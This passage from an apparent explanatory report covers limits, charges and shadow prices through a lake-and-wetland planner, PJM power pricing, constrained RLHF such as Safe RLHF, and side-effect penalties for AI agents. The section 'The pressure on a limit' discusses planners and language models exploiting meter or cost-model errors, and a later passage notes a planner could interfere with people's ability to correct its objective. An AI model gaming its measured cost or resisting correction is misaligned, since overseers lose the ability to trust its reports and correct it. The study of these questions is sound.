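A rule that the planner must keep all 20 units of wetland lowers its objective by 40. The rule's multiplier is 2, which is also the threshold that a weight on wetland has to pass, but whoever writes the rule does not need to know that figure. If computing later adds 7 instead of 3, a weight of 2.2 is no longer enough to keep all 20 units, while the rule still keeps them and lowers the planner's objective by about 47.

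Suppose a law caps the salt in the lake at 20 units. The planner produces 80 units of grain and 20 of computing, worth 220 in total. One more unit of salt would let it replace a unit of grain with a unit of computing and raise that total by 1, so the cap has a multiplier of 1. A charge on salt cannot reliably produce this plan, because the salt jumps from 40 units to none as the charge passes 1.

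Constant returns cause this jump. Suppose instead that the value of another unit of computing falls steadily from 4 at the start to 2 at the fortieth unit, so that forty units are still worth 120 in total. The planner then expands computing until another unit, after the charge, is worth no more than grain. With a charge of t, it stops at 40 − 20t units.

| Charge per unit of salt | Salt, constant returns | Salt, diminishing returns |
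|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 22 |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 40 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 18 |

Even with constant returns, a charge can keep the planner at an intermediate amount if it applies only to units above that amount. If the planner pays nothing for the first 20 units of salt and 1.1 for each unit after that, it stops at exactly 20. The charge acts as a limit that the planner can exceed by paying, and it works only while the charge per unit is above the limit's multiplier. If computing adds 7, each unit of salt above 20 brings in 5, so the planner pays the 1.1 and goes past 20.

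### When the regulator is unsure of the costs

The standard analysis of this choice is *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974). Weitzman assumed that marginal costs rise, which rules out the jump from 40 units to none. A regulator with complete knowledge can then get the same result by announcing the best price or by ordering the best quantity. Finding the right price also takes the same information as finding the right quantity. Any economic advantage of one over the other must therefore come from uncertainty.

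Let q be the amount of salt that the planner keeps out of the lake, C(q) what this costs the planner, and B(q) what it is worth to people. The regulator has to act before learning the true marginal cost, and its error has variance σ². C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″, which is zero or negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes as the lake gets cleaner. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

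Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″).

The advantage of a charge over a limit has the same sign as C″ + B″, where C″ is the slope of marginal cost and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. A charge is therefore better when marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and a limit is better when marginal benefit is steeper.

For example, suppose that in the lake with diminishing returns, a unit of computing is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0.5 more or 0.5 less than the regulator expects. A cap of 20 gives 20 units of salt in both cases. A charge of 1 gives 30 units if computing is worth more and 10 if it is worth less. Here σ² is 0.25 and C″ is 1/20.

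If every unit of salt does harm worth 1, B″ is zero and the charge is better by 2.5 on average, because it lets computing expand when computing is worth more. If the harm from each additional unit rises from 0 for the tenth to 1 for the twentieth and 2 for the thirtieth, B″ is −1/10 and the cap is better by 2.5. Weitzman's example of steeply changing benefits is pollution at the level that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

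When marginal cost is nearly flat, even a small error in setting the price sends the quantity far above or below its target. For cost curves made of straight segments, like those of a linear program, Weitzman treats the disadvantage of a price as infinite on the flat parts. That exaggerates the danger to the lake, since the salt can only vary between 0 and 40 units, but a regulator who wanted 20 would still get either 0 or 40.

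Weitzman compared a charge with a fixed quota for each producer. The charge does better when there are many producers with different costs, because the same charge leads those with low costs to cut more. Letting producers trade parts of their quotas also shifts the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply, while the total stays fixed.

Weitzman thought quantities were the better instrument where production needs close coordination. If a factory runs short of one kind of ball bearing, the machines and materials that need it stand idle. An electricity grid needs even closer coordination, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Grid operators use limits and charges together.

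### Electricity prices every five minutes

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Every few minutes, its software solves a problem much like the land and water example. Using the prices that power station owners ask, it looks for the cheapest combination of stations that meets demand, overloads no line and leaves enough spare capacity for emergencies. The price of power at each place is a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there.

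Suppose a small grid has 80 megawatts of coal power at $30 per megawatt-hour and 80 of gas power at $40, and must keep 30 megawatts in reserve. If demand is 100 megawatts, the coal plant runs fully and the gas plant supplies 20. One more megawatt-hour would come from gas, so the price of electricity is $40. The gas plant has 60 megawatts to spare, more than the required 30, so the price of reserves is zero.

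If demand rises to 150 megawatts, only 10 megawatts are left over. No plan can meet both demand and the reserve requirement, so if the requirement were rigid, the program would have no solution and no prices. Operators therefore let the program break the requirement at a fixed charge per missing megawatt, called a penalty factor. With a charge of $850, the price of power becomes $890, because another megawatt of demand uses $40 of gas power and takes a megawatt from a reserve that is already short.

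The Texas grid operator used to set reserves a day ahead. Its program now calculates every five minutes whether each megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve, according to slides published by ESIG (2026), an association of energy specialists.

PJM's price for its fastest reserves rises in steps, according to AEP Energy, a power supplier. The price is $300 when less than 190 megawatts remain above the minimum, and $850 once reserves fall below the minimum. The $850 is set before the program is solved. PJM (2026) counted 41 five-minute intervals with shortage prices in July 2026.

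PJM has tried since 2019 to raise the $850 penalty for running short of reserves. It argued that the penalty was too low because a plant owner could ask up to $2,000 for energy. In the small grid, if a neighbour offered emergency power at $1,500, the cheapest plan would be to refuse it and stay short of reserves. PJM proposed raising the penalty to $2,000 and replacing the stepped price curve with a sloping one, and estimated that this would add about $556 million a year to bills.

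The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted the proposal in 2020, but decided in 2021 that PJM had not shown that the old penalties and steps were unjust and unreasonable. FERC's *Order on Remand* (2026) left that decision in force. PJM is now trying again. *Reserve Certainty Senior Task Force Overview and Proposal First Read* (Barrett, 2026) presents a plan to charge $2,100 for any shortage of the fastest reserves. PJM's package received two thirds of the votes in a task force in July 2026, and PJM planned to file it with FERC in December after two more votes.

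The same package would price a good that the present rules leave out. PJM (2026) says its reserves mainly cover the sudden loss of a large power station. According to FERC's summary of PJM's 2019 filing, PJM argued that its reserve price curves failed to address errors in forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, so operators often had to adjust the demand forecasts and start power stations outside the market. Barrett proposes a new reserve that can respond within ten minutes. Besides any expected change in net demand, it would cover 0.4 per cent of forecast demand, 1.9 per cent of forecast wind power and 3.1 per cent of forecast solar power. With forecasts of 100,000 megawatts of demand, 5,000 of wind power and 10,000 of solar power, these percentages add up to about 805 megawatts.

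Pollution affects the dispatch only if a law limits it or power stations have to pay for it. Some of PJM's states cap carbon dioxide from power stations and make the owners buy allowances, and the owners add the cost to the prices they ask. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's market, attributes $2.34 of the average price of $72.54 in the first half of 2026 to carbon dioxide, $0.16 to nitrogen oxides and $0.00 to sulphur dioxide. These figures reflect what plant owners paid for emissions, which could be far from the harm the emissions did.

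A low charge may not change which plants run. Suppose the coal plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the gas plant 0.4. With a charge of $10 a tonne, coal power costs $40 a megawatt-hour and gas power $44, so coal still runs first. The order changes only when the charge passes $16.67 a tonne. On a real grid, with hundreds of plants, a rising charge changes the order of a few plants at a time, so emissions fall in many small steps.

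### Raising the charge during training

A regulator who wants only 20 units of salt, but doesn't know the multiplier, can find it by trial and error. Each year, the regulator raises the charge if there was too much salt and lowers it if there was less than the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same procedure to train an AI system. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns more reward. The constrained version also measures a cost that has to stay within a limit, d. If cₖ is the cost at step k and α sets the size of each change, then the usual rule, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes in words, is

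λₖ₊₁ = the larger of 0 and λₖ + α(cₖ − d).

For the lake, let the limit be 20 and α be 0.02.

| Step | Charge, constant returns | Salt | Charge, diminishing returns | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.64 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.78 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.87 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 21.6 |

The charge settles at 1 and the salt at 20 when returns diminish, but when returns are constant, the salt jumps between 40 and 0 forever. The lake then gets 20 units a year on average in the long run, but never 20 in any one year. Smaller steps would bring the charge closer to 1 without stopping the jumps in salt. Such jumps matter in machine learning because developers release one trained model, usually the last version, rather than an average of all the versions. The 2026 paper therefore looks for a method whose final version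 provably converges.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first applied constrained reinforcement learning to training language models on human judgements. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses a positive score. With J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus a margin d, they then trained the language model to

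maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, writes the update as

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J_C.

The rule changes the logarithm of λ, so λ can shrink towards zero but never reach it. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the cost is 0.5 above its limit, λ rises by about 5 per cent. Training also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so help and harm have equal weight when λ is 1, and harm has three quarters of the weight when λ is 3.

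Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of its responses to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45 per cent afterwards. They also rated the final model more helpful. Many test prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses, so neither figure measures how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

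The researchers compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much, and weights of 0.5 or less reduced safety too much. GPT-4 judged even the weights of 1 and 2 to do worse than the changing multiplier. In a convex problem with strictly diminishing returns, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would lead to the same result. Part of the changing multiplier's advantage may be that no one had to guess that weight in advance.

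When harm falls below its limit, the multiplier shrinks and training gives more weight to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. The model also gets almost no reward for being safer than the limit requires, so its safety depends heavily on where the developers set that limit.

The limit applies only to the average. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, which a limit of zero allows. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stricter limits, including HC-RLHF, which requires a high probability that the model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable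 Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Like the charge on excess salt, a fixed penalty can hold a limit only if it is at least as large as the multiplier.

Other recent papers try to reduce the computation the method needs or make it easier to adjust. Safe RLHF requires a separate reward model and cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) avoids the need for both by training the language model directly on the human comparisons. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward and cost as the model generates text.

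In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no multiplier. They prompt a language model to think of possible safety limits before it acts, and then search for actions that respect them. When GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, the method cut the growth in toxicity by 39 per cent. In a second test, on policy optimization, it made harmful side effects about 15 per cent less frequent. Without a multiplier, however, nothing automatically tightens the limits if the remaining harm is too high.

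These results do not show how well a multiplier would restrain the most capable systems. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its version on a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B.

### The pressure on a limit

A multiplier measures the gain from loosening a limit, so it also measures the gain from undercounting whatever the limit covers. With salt capped at 20 units and a multiplier of 1, a meter that misses 2 units lets the planner put 22 units into the lake and gain 2. The planner has a reason to make the meter miss another unit if doing so lowers its objective by less than 1.

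The expected fine for each excess unit also has to exceed the cap's multiplier, which is 1 here. If the planner pays 4 for each excess unit that inspectors find, and they find one in five, the expected fine is 0.8, so the planner breaks the cap. The multiplier also depends on the planner's opportunities. If computing adds 7 instead of 3, the multiplier rises from 1 to 5, and the incentive to get around the same meter and fines is five times as strong.

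This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose only the main outlet has a salt meter, and the planner can also release cooling water through a second outlet. A program that compares plans by their measured salt will choose plans that use the second outlet, because they allow more computing without adding to the measured salt.

A charge has the same weakness. If the planner pays 1.1 for each measured unit but the meter records only half the units, it pays 0.55 per actual unit, and the lake gets 40 units again. Weitzman noted that under both methods, producers have an incentive to distort what they tell the planners beforehand. Once production begins, they can hide little if someone accurately monitors output or costs. He gave open-pit mines as a case where monitoring fails, because nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into the ground. But an inspector can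 check that a mine has installed a particular treatment technology, so a limit on something easy to check may protect a river better than a limit on the pollution itself.

Safe RLHF uses a cost model to measure harm. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. During training, the language model gains the multiplier λ for each unit by which it lowers its cost score, whether the response becomes less harmful or the cost model's score is wrong. A higher λ therefore strengthens both the incentive to reduce harm and the incentive to exploit the cost model's errors.

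To guard against this, Dai and colleagues collected new judgements and retrained the cost model after each round, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to expose weaknesses. The final figure of 2.45 per cent came from human judgements rather than the cost model, which is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. *Robust General Utility* uses the same group's unified cost model to measure harm during training, so any errors in that model can pass into later work.

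A doubtful measurement can be expensive when the multiplier is high, as it is on PJM's power lines. When a line is overloaded and no power station can relieve it, PJM's program lets the line exceed its limit at a default charge of $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics reports that PJM lowers line ratings in the program, typically by 5 per cent, to trigger this charge. On a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, that 50-megawatt reduction adds $100,000 an hour to the cost the program minimizes, as long as the line stays over its lowered limit.

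In the first half of 2026, these charges made up about 20 per cent of the average power price, or roughly $6.0 billion of $29.4 billion. On the 500-kilovolt lines, PJM had lowered the limit in 95 per cent of the recorded violations. Monitoring Analytics considers about 94 per cent of the charges from lowered limits to be incorrect, and wants PJM to justify any reduction with evidence about what the lines can carry. Some margin may be prudent, since flows change between calculations. Without the charges, customers would have saved less than $6.0 billion, because other costs would then have set the price.

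A regulator can decide which measurement to improve first by multiplying each limit's multiplier by the likely measurement error. Suppose satellites measure the wetland's area to within 0.1 units, while the salt meter could be off by 5. If the multiplier is 2 for the wetland limit and 1 for the salt limit, the planner could gain only 0.2 from the error in the wetland's area but up to 5 from the error in the salt. If both errors were the same number of units, the wetland would need the better measurement because its multiplier is higher.

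This calculation measures how much the planner could gain by evading the limit. The harm to people depends on what the good is worth to them, so a limit with a multiplier near zero may still protect something irreplaceable. A simple meter may be enough while the planner has little to gain by evading it. The regulator should solve the problem again whenever the planner finds a more valuable use for the resource, because the multiplier can rise sharply before anyone tampers with the meter.

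## How can a planner allow for goods nobody has listed?

A limit or a charge protects the lake only after somebody has thought of the lake and found a way to measure its salt. For goods that nobody has listed, researchers have proposed making the planner unsure of its objective, penalizing it for change in general, correcting the objective as harm appears, and optimizing less. All of these need less information than a complete list of what people value, but each still needs some.

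### Reading the objective as evidence

Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to cross grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her objective has no penalty for lava, but adding one would not have changed the robot's behavior in the places where she tested it. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty that lava is acceptable to her.

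In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written objective as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that lead to good behaviour in the test environment. Let w be a possible set of true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and φ̃ the average amount of each feature that results from following w̃ in the test environment. The robot's belief is then

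P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is its initial belief, β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the objectives the designer could have written.

Suppose a designer tests the objective 2g + 3c on a plain with no wetland. The amount of wetland is zero under every objective, so its weight cancels out of the formula and the planner learns nothing about it. If the designer had tested the planner on marshy land, watched it drain the marsh and left the objective unchanged, the planner could infer that a unit of wetland is probably worth less than 2.

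Suppose the planner is unsure how much wetland matters and thinks its weight is 0, 1 or 4, with equal probability. The average is about 1.67, which is below the opportunity cost of 2, so a planner that maximizes expected value drains the wetland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on expected reward ignores the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average weights. Their robot instead takes a sample of possible weights and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

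The worst case depends on the planner's reference point. If the planner compares totals, a standing unit of wetland is worth 0 at worst and the grain that could replace it is worth 2, so the planner drains the wetland. If the planner counts changes from the present state, draining a unit gains 2 in grain but may lose 4, so the planner leaves the wetland alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features of the test environment worked best. That choice would not save the wetland, because the test plain had none, and a planner using the plain as its reference would count draining the wetland as no loss. The robot only has to avoid unfamiliar lava, but the planner has to preserve an unfamiliar wetland.

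The experiments used Lavaland, a grid of squares where 5 per cent of the final map was lava. Robots that followed the written objective literally often drove into the lava, while those using inverse reward design largely avoided it. In a harder version, the robots had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer's objective used those readings directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava had to be given one of those three labels. A planner that receives only totals of land and water has a similar problem with the lake.

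*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the planner can start with beliefs about the possible true objectives and update them approximately. That is still a substantial assumption if the planner cannot describe the unlisted good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones. A planner surrounded by unfamiliar features might do almost nothing. The researchers expect the solution to involve asking the designer, which makes the method partly a way of deciding when to ask.

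### Waiting to find out

Even a risk-neutral planner may have a reason to keep the wetland. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed choices that nobody can undo, such as developing a natural area. If more information may arrive later, preserving the area has extra value because it keeps the choice open.

Suppose a unit of wetland is worth 6 per period with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Clearing it brings in 2 per period, permanently. The planner looks two periods ahead. If it waits, it will know the wetland's true value before the second period.

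| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear now | 4 |
| Keep for both periods | 3 |
| Keep, then clear without learning anything | 3.5 |
| Keep, learn, then decide | 4.5 |

In the last row, the wetland is worth 1.5 on average in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps it if it is worth 6 and otherwise clears it for 2, for an average of 3. Learning adds 1 to the value of keeping the wetland for the first period, a gain economists call the option value, or quasi-option value. This is enough to make the planner keep the wetland in the first period, even though its expected value of 1.5 is below the 2 from clearing it.

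The result depends on clearing being permanent. If the planner could restore the wetland for nothing, it would clear now and restore the wetland if it turned out to be valuable, for an expected value of 5. If restoration cost more than 2 a unit, waiting would be better. A long horizon also favours waiting. Over ten periods, keeping the wetland is better even if the planner needs six periods to learn whether it is valuable.

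However, waiting helps only if someone suspects that the wetland may matter and then finds out whether it does. If the planner has no prospect of learning anything, it does best to clear now. It also clears now if the probability that a unit is worth 6 is below 1/5, and for a good that nobody has thought about, it may have no probability at all. Nearly every action is irreversible in some respect, so the planner can't use this argument to decide which irreversible changes to avoid unless it has some idea of what might be lost.

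### A general charge on change

One alternative is to make the planner pay for every change it cannot easily reverse, whether or not anyone has said that the change matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state that results from the planner's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase because breaking it would save only a little time, but a robot making an omelette should still break eggs because the reward exceeds the penalty.

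The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the planner has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, the robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the planner had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back to break, because it would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. They also project both resulting states forward, so that the penalty includes delayed effects.

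They measure the difference by relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the planner can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the planner can ever reach x and 0 if it can't. The charge is then the share of possible states that the action puts out of reach.

Suppose the planner's model records the wetland in whole units from 0 to 20, and drained wetland can never recover. Draining one unit puts 1 of the 21 states out of reach, so the penalty is β/21, and the penalty for draining all 20 units is 20 times as large. An older measure, which checked only whether the baseline state was still reachable, gave the same penalty for one unit as for 20. The planner leaves the wetland alone if β is above 42, because the penalty per unit is then more than 2. A general penalty,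 like any other fixed weight, therefore protects the wetland only above a threshold.

The size of the charge depends on how the model describes the world, not on what people value. If the model also records the lake's salt from 0 to 40 units, and the planner can't remove salt, the charge for the first unit of salt is β/41, about half the charge for draining a unit of wetland.

The total charge also can't exceed β, because the planner can't put more than all the states out of reach. Once it has drained the whole wetland, the first unit of salt adds only β/861 to the charge. With β at 50, the planner would drain the wetland and put 40 units of salt in the lake, because the charge is almost 50 but doing so raises its objective by 80 compared with protecting both. A charge high enough to protect either good on its own can therefore fail to protect them together.

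Attainable utility preservation replaces the count of states with a set of other objectives. For each action a, the planner's reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best total that the planner could still achieve on the i-th of n auxiliary objectives. These can be arbitrary. If one objective values wetland at 1 a unit and another values only grain, draining a unit lowers the first total by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the charge is λ/2.

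When the amount of a resource changes slightly, the best total attainable under an objective changes by that amount times the resource's shadow price under that objective. The method therefore penalizes the planner, for each unit of a resource it uses up, by roughly the average of the shadow prices that other objectives would put on that resource. This could protect a good that nobody listed if some of those objectives depend on it.

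*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them.

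They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each view of the game into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary objective. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, with random new cells appearing | 39% | 111% |
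| Build grey cells, no random cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This result was notable because a year earlier *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the games, had said that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. But the benefit varied widely between tasks, and the researchers tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting grid protected the green cells better in two of the static games, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when random cells appeared. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, their agent stopped moving.

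Later researchers have adapted the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalizes an agent only for changes that make other totals worse, while the original formula also penalizes improvements. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of Qᵢ and adjusts λ during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. SafeLife did not measure what an agent would give up to avoid such harm.

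The main objection is that the planner must be able to observe whatever it is supposed to preserve. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this limits existing impact measures to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because advanced agents act in environments that nobody can fully observe. In SafeLife, the green cells were on the screen even though the reward left them out. If a planner's model leaves out the lake, however, neither formula penalizes the salt.

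Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that somehow holds every unlisted attribute constant. If its objective values the listed attributes as people do, every gain in the objective is a gain for people, but how much it can gain depends on where it starts. If the recommender starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and revenue and engagement quality at 1, those levels already use up all the resources, so the robot cannot raise people's total above 16, although 20 is possible. If all four attributes start at 3, it can raise the total from 12 to about 18.8. They also regard holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant as a hard problem in itself.

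### Correcting the objective along the way

People can also let the planner change unlisted goods, then revise the list themselves when necessary. In another version of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the planner off.

This is useless against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The best policy is then to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces unlisted attributes only when doing so frees resources for listed ones.

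For such a robot, people should list the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones where another unit of resources would do people the most good. Theorem 3 in their paper shows that any small enough change that raises the objective based on this list also makes people better off. People can repeat this with a new list as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. The guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

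In the recommender, people can begin by listing revenue and engagement quality. If the robot takes resources only from diversity, it can raise both to about 4.12 while diversity falls to the same level. Well-being stays at 7, and the total is about 19.4. Three sensitivities are now equal, so no pair is clearly the one to list.

People can still reach 20 if the robot holds every unlisted attribute constant. People list the most and least sensitive attributes, let the robot trade one against the other, and repeat. Here, three such trades bring all four attributes to 5. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state if utility is concave and costs are convex.

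Neth replies that this assumes away the original problem. People use proxies because they can't measure some goods, but here they may have to list any attribute, including those they can't measure. They also have to know its sensitivity, which requires measuring true utility. The procedure that reaches the best state also requires the robot to hold some attributes constant, even though nobody may be able to measure them.

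This is a serious objection to the guarantee of reaching the best state. It is weaker against the first few corrections, because people only need to know roughly which goods most need resources. At the start, another unit of resources would do seven times as much good in revenue as in diversity, so even a poor estimate would rank them correctly. As the sensitivities become more equal, they get harder to rank, but a small step based on the wrong ranking also does less harm.

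Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the objective continually. People can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. Their theorems cover only objectives that the designer fixes in advance, so they don't show how much updating would help.

Correcting the planner's objective doesn't restore goods it has already destroyed. If people inspect a wetland every quarter, a planner that drains one unit a month can destroy three units before they object, but if it drains all 20 in a week, the inspection comes too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the planner move slowly is therefore essential, and so is their condition that it not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

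### Optimizing less

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, which he calls chill optimization. People start with the best proxy they can write and let the planner optimize it. When things seem to be getting worse overall, they stop the planner, look for a better proxy and try again. They don't have to measure every good or say how much things have changed, as long as they can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall.

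If the recommender moves resources evenly, people stop it at the best total of 20. If it cuts diversity and well-being first, they stop it almost at once, after a small loss. So the strategy doesn't guarantee improvement, but it limits the harm as long as people notice the decline promptly. If they don't notice until revenue reaches 7, they gain nothing.

Neth acknowledges that the direction may be hard to judge. The effects may appear late, or a drought may harm a wetland that the planner has left alone. In a lake that slowly gets saltier, fish catches might hold steady for years and then collapse, so people watching the catches would stop the planner too late.

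Another approach limits the search from the start. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a planner that ranks possible actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. The actions come from a base distribution, such as what people would ordinarily do. Since the planner picks from a fraction q of that distribution, it can make no kind of action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so the expected amount of any harm that can't be negative is at most 1/q times its ordinary level.

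The earlier example of faulty scores shows how this helps. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the planner badly overrates one plan in a thousand. A planner that picks at random from the top 10 per cent picks an overrated plan at most 1 per cent of the time, and its choice is worth about 9.5 on average. If it narrows the choice to the top 0.1 per cent, nearly every plan left is an overrated one, and the average falls to about 5.

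This protection is only as good as the base distribution. If farmers ordinarily drain wetlands, a planner that chooses from their most profitable plans will probably drain them too. Ordinary behaviour must also be very safe when the possible harm is very large. If it causes a disaster once in a million times, the guarantee for q = 10 per cent limits the planner's risk only to one in 100,000.

Marklund and colleagues limit optimization more gradually. They let P₀ choose evenly among the best uninformed policies. The planner then chooses the distribution P that maximizes

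λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a higher λ means more optimization. Their result that limited optimization of some proxy beats the best uninformed policy, which they call Goldilocks' Law, applies to this planner.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't help a designer choose the proxy or λ. A designer with a misleading proxy might do worse than the uninformed policy at every λ. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also reduce the value an AI system can produce. So a company in a competitive market would have a reason to loosen them.

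### Filling the gaps in a contract

Employers have always had to give workers incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare a robot and a human worker who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. When a vase later appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker goes around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases.

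The worker knows that the contract has implied terms as well as written ones. A worker who breaks the vase could have to pay for it, lose the job or a good reputation, or feel ashamed. Laws, courts and social norms supply these terms, so employers don't have to think of every possible harm in advance.

Contracts are incomplete for reasons that also apply to objectives. The people who write contracts can't foresee everything, extra terms take effort to write, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a question open on purpose until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that missing terms are a basic feature of delegating work, and that better drafting alone won't remove them.

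Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict whether a community would judge an action to be wrong, and that count such a judgement as a loss. They consider giving a system a full list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether the worker should spare the vase, for example, depends on the circumstances. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase may be sacred to those same patients.

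That would give the planner a price for the lake even if its designer had never heard of the lake. The planner would only have to predict how households on the shore would react to salt in their water. The price would also distinguish a lake people use from a puddle nobody would miss, which a general charge on change would not do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present this as a conjecture and a research programme, and report no experiments. Whose judgement the system predicts also matters. A Soviet official who predicted his superiors' reactions would have kept diverting water to the cotton fields. The people on the shore of the Aral Sea would have judged differently, but they had little power to punish anyone.

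A planner that counts only the penalties it expects also has no reason to avoid damage that nobody will discover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore model their approach on how people internalize norms and feel guilty about breaking them even when nobody else finds out. A planner built this way would predict whether the households would object if they knew about the salt. But it will predict no objection if neither it nor the households know that salt kills the fish.

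## Do today's AI systems treat unlisted goods as free?

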